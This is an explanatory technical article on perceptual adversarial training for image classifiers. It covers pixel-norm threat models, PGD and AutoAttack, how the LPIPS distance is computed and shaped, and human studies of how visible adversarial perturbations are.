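# Perceptual adversarial training with learned image similarity metrics

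## Adversarial examples, threat models and adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains image classifiers to keep giving the right label when someone has altered a picture in ways that people would not notice. Older adversarial training methods measure the size of an alteration by comparing pixels. PAT instead uses LPIPS, a distance between images that is computed by a neural network and roughly follows human judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021.

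An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it. Slight alterations are dangerous because people can't respond to a change they don't see. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) points out that, by contrast, an airport guard who spots a disguised person can stop them.

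Given a classifier F, an image x of class c, a distance D and a limit ε, an altered image x̂ is an adversarial example if F(x) = c, F(x̂) ≠ c and D(x, x̂) ≤ ε. The last condition defines the threat model, which is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker is allowed to use. Robustness is only meaningful relative to a threat model, so it depends heavily on the choice of D.

### Pixel distances and the two datasets

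Most research has taken D from a single family of distances, the Lp norms:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x_i-\hat{x}_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here d is the number of colour values in the image. With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance, which adds up changes across the whole image. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value.

CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets in the PAT experiments, consists of 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image is stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, which give the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Laidlaw and colleagues test with an L∞ limit of 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps of brightness, and with an L2 limit of 1. Under the L2 limit, an attacker can change one value from 0 to 1 or shift all 3,072 by about 4.6 steps each. Shifting all of them by 8 steps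 is allowed under the L∞ limit, but it gives an L2 distance of 1.74, which exceeds the L2 limit.

The second dataset, ImageNet-100, has larger photographs. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used it in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* because adversarial training on the full ImageNet collection takes so much computation. It contains every tenth ImageNet class when the classes are sorted by their identifiers in WordNet, a database of English word meanings.

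### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training means training on the worst altered inputs that can be found within a threat model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In the formula, L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true label y. The attacker searches the set S of permitted changes for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The trainer then adjusts the network's weights θ to minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data. If the worst-case loss is close to zero for every image, no attack inside S succeeds, but attacks outside S still might.

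Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ limit, one step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The attack starts at a random point inside the allowed set. It then moves each colour value by α in the direction that increases the loss, given by the sign of the gradient ∇L. If the step leaves the set, the projection Π moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. This means clipping each value to within ε of the original under an L∞ limit, or shrinking the whole change until its length is ε under an L2 limit. L2 attacks also step along the gradient itself instead of its sign. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

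For each batch of images, adversarial training attacks the current network, replaces the clean images with the altered ones, and updates the weights. The update is based on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst-case input can be used to lower the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold, because these networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in practice the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

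To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with higher loss. Their adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a wide network reached 95.2% after ordinary training but 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Small networks did worse, and some assigned every image to the same class. Later methods have improved on these 2017 figures, but adversarial training still commonly reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

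### Measuring robustness with AutoAttack

A defence can look strong because the attack against it was weak. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated results to two features of standard PGD: the fixed step size, which evaluators must choose and often choose badly, and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's raw outputs by a large constant can therefore disable PGD without changing any of the network's decisions.

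Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune:

- a version of PGD that halves its step when progress stalls, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss that rescaling the outputs does not affect;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the classifier.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. AutoAttack became the standard test. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to score defences and by 2022 covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Laidlaw and colleagues use AutoAttack for all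 their L2 and L∞ results.

### Attacks that do not work pixel by pixel

AutoAttack makes testing within an Lp bound more reliable, but it does not test attacks outside that bound, which real attackers are free to use. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. They argue that a defence should be tested against held-out attacks, meaning attack types not used to train it. The PAT experiments include three such attacks alongside L2 and L∞.

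*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduces StAdv, an attack that moves pixels. Each pixel in the new image takes its colour from a slightly displaced point in the original, and a penalty on moving neighbouring pixels differently keeps the warping smooth.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) presents ReColorAdv, an attack that changes an image's colours by applying one function to every pixel. All pixels of a given red, for example, become the same lighter red. The function cannot shift any colour by more than a set amount, and it must change similar colours in similar ways. Because edges and shading are preserved, the colours can change more before anyone notices than they could if each pixel changed independently.

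The JPEG attack, from Kang and colleagues, runs PGD on the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses to describe small patches of an image. It keeps the change to those coefficients within an L∞ limit and then converts the result back to pixels.

| Attack | What changes | Limit on CIFAR-10 | Limit on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | every colour value, slightly | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| L2 | colour values, within a total budget | 1 | about 4.7 |
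| StAdv | positions of pixels | as in the original attack | 0.05 |
| ReColorAdv | whole colours at once | as in the original attack | 0.06 |
| JPEG | compression coefficients | not tested | 0.125 |

*Main test limits in Laidlaw and colleagues. The L2 limits assume colour values from 0 to 1; the last three rows use each attack's own units.*

Training against one of these attacks may do little against another. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on L∞ attacks and measured 49% accuracy under L∞ attack, 19% under L2, 55% under ReColorAdv (recolouring) and 5% under StAdv (warping). Some protection did carry over to recolouring, since an ordinary network scores 0.4% under ReColorAdv.

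### Why pixel distance is a poor measure of visibility

Xiao and colleagues explain the failure with a simple case, in which a picture is shifted sideways by one pixel. It looks the same to a person, but its L2 distance from the original can be large. If a CIFAR-sized image is black on the left and white on the right, a one-pixel shift to the right turns a column of 32 pixels from white to black, changing 96 colour values by the full amount. The L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, nearly ten times the test limit. Real photographs have many edges where a shift changes pixel values. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated to fool a classifier, and found L2 distances of at least 15.83 and L∞ distances of at least 0.87. An Lp bound large enough to include such images would also include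 noise that hides the object.

A small Lp distance is therefore not necessary for two images to look alike. Sharif and colleagues set out to show it is not sufficient either. They made pairs of attacked images at the same distance from the original, one made to look similar to it and the other to look different, and asked people to name the object. At an L2 distance of 6 on CIFAR-10, people were correct on 93% of the originals, 89% of the similar-looking versions and 57% of the different-looking ones. At an L∞ distance of 0.1, the figures were 91%, 79% and 36%.

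This second result is less relevant to the PAT experiments because its distances of 6 and 0.1 are several times the CIFAR-10 limits of 1 and 8/255 (about 0.03). Sharif and colleagues concede that people might not be fooled at lower thresholds. At the usual limits, the main problem with Lp bounds is that they leave out too many perturbations.

SSIM, an older hand-designed measure of similarity, does not solve the problem either. It compares the structure of two images and scores identical ones at 1. Sharif and colleagues found that it gave 0.36 to a picture of a horse and a slightly moved copy of that picture, but 0.89 to pictures of two different animals.

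### Imperceptible and unrestricted changes

Mądry and colleagues had already named broader notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for future work. Laidlaw and colleagues start with an ideal perceptual threat model. Let d\*(x, x̃) be the true perceptual distance, or how different two images look to people, and let ε\* be the threshold below which people cannot tell them apart. The threat model contains every x̃ with d\*(x, x̃) ≤ ε\*. It would include small pixel noise, gentle warping and faint recolouring, as well as imperceptible changes that nobody has yet thought of. But no formula for d\* exists, and ε\* may differ from picture to picture. PAT needs a distance that a computer can evaluate millions of times, so it uses LPIPS in place of d\*.

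Even the ideal set excludes many adversarial examples. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers need not stay close to an original image, or even start from one. An attacker may submit any image that all human judges agree is clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle, and wins if the classifier confidently picks the wrong class. A photo of a bicycle with a bright printed patch over part of the frame would qualify, because people would notice the patch but still recognize the bicycle. Such patches fall outside the perceptual threat model, so PAT is not designed to stop them.

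Papers differ on what "unrestricted" means. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes large and visible modifications that do not mislead people, but *SCOOTER* (2025) requires that people rate the altered images as hardly more modified than real ones. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues tested six published attacks with 346 participants. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models (a kind of image generator), and all six failed the requirement. The absence of pixel limits is therefore not evidence that an attack's changes are invisible. Laidlaw and colleagues adopt a wider definition from Brown and colleagues, in which unrestricted attacks include both perceptible and imperceptible changes.

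### Clean, union and unseen mean accuracy

A classifier's clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered images. Union accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every attack in a list. Unseen mean accuracy is its average accuracy under the attack types not used during training.

The unseen mean and union accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a classifier labels 100 unaltered images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 100%. An L2 attack fools it on images 1 to 20, an L∞ attack on 21 to 40, StAdv on 41 to 60 and ReColorAdv on 61 to 80. Accuracy is 80% under each attack. If the classifier was trained against L2 attacks, the unseen mean is the average over the other three, which is also 80%. But the classifier is correct under all four attacks only on images 81 to 100, so union accuracy is 20%. If every attack had succeeded on the same 20 images, union accuracy would have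 been 80%. Union accuracy measures performance against an attacker who can try every method on each image. For the L∞-trained network with accuracies of 49%, 19%, 5% and 55% under the individual attacks, it is 1%.

The published mean accuracies against unseen attacks cover different attacks for different networks. Laidlaw and colleagues report 19.6% for this network, but its accuracies under L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv average 26.2%. The mean falls to 19.6% only if it includes the 0% the network scored under their own LPIPS-based attack. Their means for PAT networks exclude that attack, because PAT trains on a variant of it, and include L∞, which this network's mean omits. Union accuracy is the safer basis for comparison because it covers the same attacks for every network.

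## The LPIPS distance and the set of images it allows

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) came out of research on generating and restoring images. Programs that sharpen, colour or synthesize images need a training loss that penalizes visible errors. Pixel distance is a poor choice because a blurred photograph looks very different from the original but is close to it in L2 distance. Many researchers had therefore begun to run the program's output and the target image through VGG, a network that classifies photographs, and penalize differences between the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

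Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) measured how well such distances match human judgement in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They collected 484,000 judgements of small image patches, 64 pixels on a side, and found that activations from several networks agreed with people better than SSIM and other older formulas. LPIPS is the distance they built from those activations. A higher value means that two images are less alike, despite the word "similarity" in the name. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, researchers mostly used LPIPS to develop and evaluate image generators. Matt Jordan and colleagues were the first to use it to measure adversarial distortions, in 2019.

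### Computing the distance

Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a grid of positions that covers the image. At every position there is a list of numbers, one per channel, and each channel responds to a different kind of pattern. For two images, the version of LPIPS in the PAT experiments works as follows:

1. Run both images through a network g and record the activations at L chosen layers.
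2. At each position, divide the list of channel values by its L2 length, so that the new length is 1.
3. Divide everything in layer l by the square root of the layer's width times its height, √(w_l h_l).
4. Join the results from all the layers into one long vector, φ(x).
5. Take the L2 distance between the two vectors.

With ĝ_l for the activations after step 2, the formula is

$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\ \ldots,\ \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

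Squaring the distance makes the purpose of step 3 easier to see:

$$d(x_1,x_2)^2=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{w_lh_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\|\hat g_{l,ij}(x_1)-\hat g_{l,ij}(x_2)\big\|_2^2$$

Each layer contributes an average over its positions. With a sum, the early layers would dominate, since their grids have many more positions than those of later layers. Step 2 removes the length of each list of activations and keeps only its direction. Two lists at an angle θ contribute 2 − 2cos θ, so LPIPS grows with the angle between them.

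The original formula from Zhang and colleagues omits the final square root, so a distance of 0.5 in the PAT experiments would be 0.25 on the original scale, even with the same network and no learned weights. Taking the root also ensures the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two images is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

The choice of layers depends on the network. For AlexNet and VGG-16, Laidlaw and colleagues use the same layers as Zhang and colleagues. They train ResNet-50 as the classifier.

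| Network | Activations that LPIPS compares |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | after each of the first five ReLU functions, which set negative values to zero |
| VGG-16 | just before each of the five max-pooling layers, which shrink the grid |
| ResNet-50 | outputs of the four main groups of layers, conv2_x to conv5_x |

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels. The first image produces the activations (3, 4) and the second produces (4, 3). Both have Euclidean length 5, so step 2 divides them by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). These differ by 0.2 in each channel, so the distance is √(0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.283.

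Now suppose the layer has a 2 × 2 grid, and only one of its four positions changes in this way. Step 3 divides by √4 = 2, so the distance falls to 0.141. If all four positions changed equally, the distance would be 0.283 again. The total distance across layers is the square root of the sum of their squared distances, so if a second layer contributed 0.2, the total would be √(0.141² + 0.2²), or about 0.245.

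If the second image instead produces (6, 8), step 2 turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8), and the distance is zero. Multiplying all the channels at a position by the same factor therefore does not change the layer's contribution. The change may still affect the distance at a later layer, because the network passes on the original activations and normalizes them only to compute the distance. But two different images can have an LPIPS distance of zero if their normalized activations match at every chosen layer, and attackers can exploit this. Because of these zero distances, Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, treat LPIPS as a semi-metric, which has the usual properties of a distance except that zero need not mean "identical".

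The normalization also limits how large the distance can be. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so two lists can be at most at right angles, where their distance is √2. With AlexNet's five layers, the largest possible LPIPS distance is √10, or about 3.16. The PAT experiments on CIFAR-10 use an AlexNet limit of 0.5 for testing. Within that limit, a change spread evenly over all positions and layers could turn each list of activations by about 13 degrees.

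### The learned weights

The learned part of LPIPS is a set of weights, one for each channel, that multiply the normalized activations before the comparison. Zhang and colleagues fitted these weights to the judgements of people who saw an original patch and two distorted versions and picked the version closer to the original. A small additional network predicted each choice from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusted the weights to improve the predictions while the image network stayed fixed. Whenever a weight became negative, the researchers reset it to zero, since a larger difference in one channel should not make two patches count as more alike.

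AlexNet has 1,152 such weights, and about half of them ended at zero, including nearly 80% in the first layer and 28% in the fifth. The weights raised average agreement with human choices only slightly, from 68.9% to 69.8%.

Laidlaw and colleagues set all the weights to 1, which avoids having to collect human judgements to fit them. Fitted weights also pose a problem when the network that measures distance is the one being trained, because a weight fitted to a channel may no longer suit it once training has changed what the channel responds to. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, give this as a reason for not reusing the original weights in their training method.

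### The LPIPS ball

The LPIPS ball of radius ε around an image x is the set

$$B(x,\varepsilon)=\{\tilde x\in[0,1]^d:\ \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

where d is the number of colour values in the image. Laidlaw and colleagues call the threat model that allows exactly these images the neural perceptual threat model.

The condition describes a round ball in the space of activations, but most points in that space don't correspond to any image. Voráček and Hein describe the points that do as a kind of curved surface, with no more dimensions than the image has colour values. An attacker can use only the part of this surface that lies inside the ball, and the corresponding set of images can have a complicated shape in pixel space.

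An Lp ball is convex, so blending any two permitted images gives another permitted image. An LPIPS ball need not be convex. As a simple example, suppose an image has a single grey value t, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a network has two channels that output 1 and |t − 0.5|. Black and white produce identical activations, (1, 0.5), so the distance between them is zero. Mid-grey produces (1, 0), at a distance of 0.46 from both. With ε = 0.2, the ball around black consists of two separate pieces, the values below about 0.23 and those above about 0.77. It contains black and white but not their average, so it is not convex. Real networks are far more complicated, but they can also map quite different inputs to similar activations.

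This irregular shape makes attacks harder to run. PGD's projection step needs only a single formula for the L2 and L∞ norms, but Kireev and colleagues note that projection onto an LPIPS ball has no closed-form expression. An attack must instead search for a nearby permitted image, which may not be the nearest one.

Very close to x, the shape is simpler. Let J be the Jacobian of φ at x, a table of how fast each normalized activation changes as each colour value changes. For a small change δ,

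$$d(x,x+\delta)\approx\|J\delta\|_2$$

so a very small LPIPS ball is roughly an ellipsoid, stretched in the directions to which the network responds least. If activations change at a rate of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the ball extends twenty times as far in the second. Where the rate is zero, this approximation sets no limit at all. An L2 ball, by contrast, extends equally far in every direction.

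Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, measured this stretching around one test photograph. They mixed blur and a colour change in varying proportions and traced the mixtures that gave equal distances. The ratio of the curve's longest radius to its shortest was 1.06 for pixel error, which is nearly a circle, and 1.61 for LPIPS computed with VGG. The curve covers only one two-dimensional slice of a space with many thousands of dimensions, so the stretching may be much greater elsewhere. The ratio also changes from photograph to photograph, because J depends on x. One value of ε can therefore allow a barely visible change to one picture and an obvious change to another. *E-LPIPS* (2019) demonstrates this unevenness with images built to expose it, and its summary describes LPIPS as having "high perceptual non-uniformity".

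### What the ball leaves out

Evidence from Voráček and Hein shows that an LPIPS ball often does not contain the older Lp threat models at the radii in use. Their classifier stores reference points, called prototypes, in the space of activations and gives each image the label of the nearest one. The triangle inequality guarantees that no change smaller than (b − a)/2 can alter the label, where a is the distance from the image to the nearest prototype of the correct class and b is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. For example, if a = 0.6 and b = 1.4, the label is safe up to a distance of 0.4. Voráček and Hein tightened this guarantee by using the fact that normalized activations have a fixed length and are never negative.

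On CIFAR-10, they proved that 40.5% of test images keep their correct label throughout an LPIPS ball of the size that Laidlaw and colleagues use for testing. Yet L∞ attacks with the usual limit of 8/255 reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 0%. The successful attacks on that 40.5% must therefore have fallen outside the LPIPS ball.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples from their L2, L∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13 from the originals, more than twice the test limit of 0.5. If PAT protects against these attacks, it must often protect against images outside the ball on which it was trained.

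### Self-bounded and externally bounded distances

The network g that measures distance can be the classifier f itself or a separate network. Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded in the first case and externally bounded in the second. Both networks are fixed during an attack, so the ball is fixed either way. The choice matters more during training, because in self-bounded training every update to the classifier's weights also changes φ, and with it the set of images the attacker may use. An external network is already trained, so the ball around each image stays the same throughout training.

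The amount of image change that a given ε allows also depends on the network used to measure distance. On ImageNet-100, AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large as ResNet-50 distances, so Laidlaw and colleagues pair an AlexNet limit of 0.5 with a ResNet-50 limit of 0.25. AlexNet's extra layer explains little of this gap, because if all layers contributed equally, having five instead of four would raise the distance by only about 12%.

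No fixed conversion factor works either. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was about 1.3, with ResNet-50 distances taken from a network that had already gone through PAT:

| CIFAR-10 | Self-bounded (ResNet-50) | Externally bounded (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the test attacks | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| Training limit ε | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average attack distance beyond the limit | 76% | 13% |

*Distances and training limits in Laidlaw and colleagues.*

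The AlexNet limit is twice the limit used in the other form of training, but the test attacks are only about 1.3 times as far away when measured with AlexNet. The AlexNet-bounded classifier therefore trains on a ball that reaches much closer to those attacks, so comparing the two forms of training partly means comparing balls of different effective size.

Image size also affects how well LPIPS matches human judgment. When Saini and colleagues doubled the resolution of a standard set of test images, the rank correlation between VGG-based LPIPS and human ratings fell from 0.757 to 0.661. An LPIPS limit chosen for one resolution may therefore not suit another.

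In their main tests, Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet to compute LPIPS for every classifier they attack. If they used each classifier's own activations instead (a self-bounded test), the set of allowed images would differ between classifiers, and a classifier could score well just because its set was small.

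## How well LPIPS matches what people can see

PAT depends on LPIPS to separate changes people would miss from changes they would notice. Researchers have checked how well it does this with two kinds of human data. In a two-alternative test (2AFC), the kind used to fit the LPIPS weights, a person picks which of two altered images is closer to the original. This ranks the changes by size, even when both are obvious. In a same-or-different test, a person sees two images one after the other and says whether they are identical. This measures whether people notice a change at all, which is what matters for a threat model.

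### The BAPPS judgements

The 484,000 judgements behind LPIPS, each a choice between two alternatives, make up most of a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). Zhang and colleagues took patches of photographs and distorted each in two ways, for example with blur, noise, colour shifts, warping or JPEG compression. Other patches came from neural networks and from real programs that sharpen, colour or interpolate images. The patches were small so that people would compare edges and textures rather than what the picture showed. Some of the distortions resemble the attacks in the PAT experiments, but nobody had optimized them to fool a classifier.

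A metric's score is the share of people who chose the version to which it assigns the smaller distance. If four out of five people prefer the first version, a metric that assigns it the smaller distance scores 80%. One person's choice would match another's only 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Scored by how often they match each other, people averaged 73.9% across six test sets.

| Measure | All six test sets | Traditional distortions | Colourized images |
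|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% | 59.9% | 63.5% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 60.3% | 58.1% |
| Untrained network | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| VGG | 67.0% | 70.1% | 60.2% |
| AlexNet | 68.9% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| People | 73.9% | 80.8% | 68.8% |

*Agreement with human choices in Zhang and colleagues. The three network rows use LPIPS without learned weights, and guessing would score 50%.*

AlexNet closes about half of the gap between L2 and people. Its lead over L2 is almost 11 points on traditional distortions but only 1.5 points on automatically coloured images, where VGG does worse than L2. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) notes that agreement with people can fall as a network's classification performance rises.

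In a two-alternative test, people can choose which aspect of similarity to focus on. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a same-or-different test, which has a correct answer. They collected three answers for each of 9,600 pairs of patches. People called only 27.9% of the distorted pairs "same", so most of the distortions in BAPPS are visible. The researchers then scored each metric on whether it gave the smallest distances to the pairs that people most often called "same". Across metrics, these scores had a correlation of 0.928 with the two-alternative scores, which suggests that the two-alternative results reflect more than personal taste. But both scores depend only on the order of the distances, so neither gives a value of ε below which changes become invisible.

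### The Mechanical Turk study

Laidlaw and colleagues asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether pairs of images were the same or different. Each pair consisted of a photograph from ImageNet-100 and an adversarial example made from it. The researchers made each adversarial example by attacking a classifier that they had trained to resist that same attack. Participants saw the two images in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for 250 milliseconds in between. An attack's visibility is the share of its pairs that participants called "different".

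The study tested the L∞, L2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks and two new ones that search inside the LPIPS ball. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) takes steps measured in LPIPS and projects back into the ball, while the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) penalizes leaving it. The researchers ran each of the seven attacks at three strengths and collected about 14,000 annotations of 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. Participants also saw pairs of identical images and called 4.1% of these "different".

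| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2/255: 7% | 4/255: 11% | 8/255: 39% |
| L2 | 2.4: 8% | 4.7: 12% | 9.4: 51% |
| JPEG | 0.0625: 6% | 0.125: 16% | 0.25: 51% |
| StAdv | 0.025: 8% | 0.05: 17% | 0.1: 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03: 14% | 0.06: 42% | 0.12: 75% |
| PPGD | 0.25: 7% | 0.5: 9% | 1: 25% |
| LPA | 0.25: 14% | 0.5: 27% | 1: 45% |

*Limit and visibility for each attack in Laidlaw and colleagues. L2 limits assume colour values from 0 to 1, and the PPGD and LPA limits are AlexNet distances.*

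There were 21 combinations of attack and strength, so each percentage is based on about 670 answers on average. Differences of a point or two, such as 11% versus 12%, could easily be due to chance. Because the error rate on identical pairs was 4.1%, figures of 6% to 8% are close to the lowest the test could produce.

For each combination, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the visibility of the changes with the average LPIPS distance between the altered images and their originals. LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of r = 0.94, higher than L2, SSIM and LPIPS computed with other networks. The correlation was almost as strong with an ordinary ResNet-50. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated with visibility better than L2 did. Laidlaw and colleagues take this as reassurance about the early stages of self-bounded training, when the classifier has not yet learned much.

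They concluded that the LPIPS threat model closely matches the set of changes that people cannot perceive. The correlation supports the narrower claim that, among these seven attacks, a larger average AlexNet distance generally meant that more people noticed the change. This held even though some attacks move pixels and others recolour them. PAT depends on this property because it uses a single ε to limit many kinds of change.

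The study also gave the researchers a way to choose comparable test limits. An L2 distance of 4.7 and a StAdv limit of 0.05 are in different units, so they can't be compared directly, but the share of changes that participants noticed can be. The medium limits became the test limits for ImageNet-100. They are reasonably well matched for L∞, L2, JPEG and StAdv, where participants noticed 11% to 17% of changes, but participants noticed 42% of ReColorAdv's changes. Its small limit, at 14%, would have been a better match. The ImageNet-100 tests therefore include an attack that people often notice, which makes them harder for every classifier than tests limited to barely visible changes.

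### From average visibility to individual images

The correlation of 0.94 is between averages, so it doesn't show that LPIPS can identify which individual images look altered. Suppose two attacks each alter 100 photographs, and people notice 10 of the first attack's changes and 40 of the second's. A metric that gave every image from the first attack a distance of 0.3 and every image from the second a distance of 0.6 would rank the attacks correctly without distinguishing the images people noticed from those they didn't. Some of the correlation also comes from raising the strength of each attack, which makes the changes more visible and increases the distance under almost any sensible metric.

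LPIPS distances can vary a lot between images attacked in the same way at the same strength. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.07, for images attacked with an L∞ limit of 8/255. *RAID* therefore treats a low LPIPS value as evidence of less measured distortion, but not as evidence that people can't see the change. The same caution applies to PAT, whose threat model sets a limit for each image separately. The Mechanical Turk results make it plausible that changes within a smaller ball are less visible on average, but they don't establish that every image in the ball looks unaltered.

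The results for PPGD and LPA are more direct evidence against that stronger claim. Both attacks had the same AlexNet limit of 0.5, but participants called 27% of LPA's pairs "different" and only 9% of PPGD's. Subtracting the 4.1% error rate leaves about 23% and 5%. LPA was more visible at a limit of 0.25 (14%) than PPGD was at 0.5. Since ε is only an upper limit, PPGD's images may have been closer to the originals on average, which would explain part of the difference. The ball of radius 0.5 still contains many changes that people notice, and a strong attack finds them. A limit of 0.5 is therefore too large if the ball is meant to contain only imperceptible changes, at least on ImageNet-100. A smaller ε would exclude some of the visible changes, but it could also exclude invisible ones with larger distances.

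Visibility also rises gradually. For L2 it goes from 8% to 12% to 51% as the limit doubles twice. The ideal threat model assumes a sharp threshold ε\*, but in practice someone has to decide how many viewers may notice a change. How many notice also depends on how they view the images. One second per image gives little time for inspection, and people might notice more if they could compare the two side by side. But a person who sees an adversarial example in ordinary use usually has no original to compare it with. Fazlija and colleagues tested that situation by asking people to rate single images. This differs from asking whether two images match, because an image can differ visibly from its original and still look like an ordinary photograph.

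This calibration doesn't cover CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants only ImageNet-100 images, and their CIFAR-10 limits came from elsewhere. The CIFAR-10 tests use an L∞ limit of 8/255, which participants noticed 39% of the time on ImageNet-100. That rate may not hold for images 32 pixels wide, where noise may be easier or harder to see. The AlexNet with the correlation of 0.94 was trained on ImageNet, whereas the one that bounded PAT on CIFAR-10 was trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 experiments can still show whether training on an LPIPS ball helps against other attacks, but there is no direct human evidence that the ball approximates what people cannot see in CIFAR-10 images.

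### LPIPS against newer metrics

Newer metrics agree with people far better than LPIPS does when images differ in content or layout. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called NIGHTS to test this. They used Stable Diffusion to generate sets of three pictures from the same prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category name. The pictures vary in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape and number of objects. Starting from 100,000 sets, they ran ten rounds of two-alternative tests, dropped any set on which people disagreed, and kept 20,019 sets with at least six unanimous votes each.

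LPIPS matched the human choice in 70.7% of the NIGHTS test sets. DISTS, a metric from 2020 that also uses VGG activations, reached 86.0%. The new DreamSim metric, which combines three large vision networks, reached 96.2%. Fu and colleagues had fine-tuned those networks on other judgements from NIGHTS, so DreamSim was trained on the same kind of question as the test. Even before fine-tuning, the three networks together scored 90.8%.

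LPIPS does about as well as DreamSim on blur, noise and compression, which are closer to what most attacks do. Fu and colleagues compared metrics with human quality ratings in two older collections of distorted images, TID2013 and KADID-10k. LPIPS had rank correlations of 0.838 and 0.883 with the ratings, slightly ahead of DreamSim at 0.814 and 0.868. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) also found little difference on BAPPS, where DreamSim scored 73.1% and a variant of LPIPS trained to resist attack scored 72.8%. On NIGHTS, the same two metrics scored 96.2% and 71.6%.

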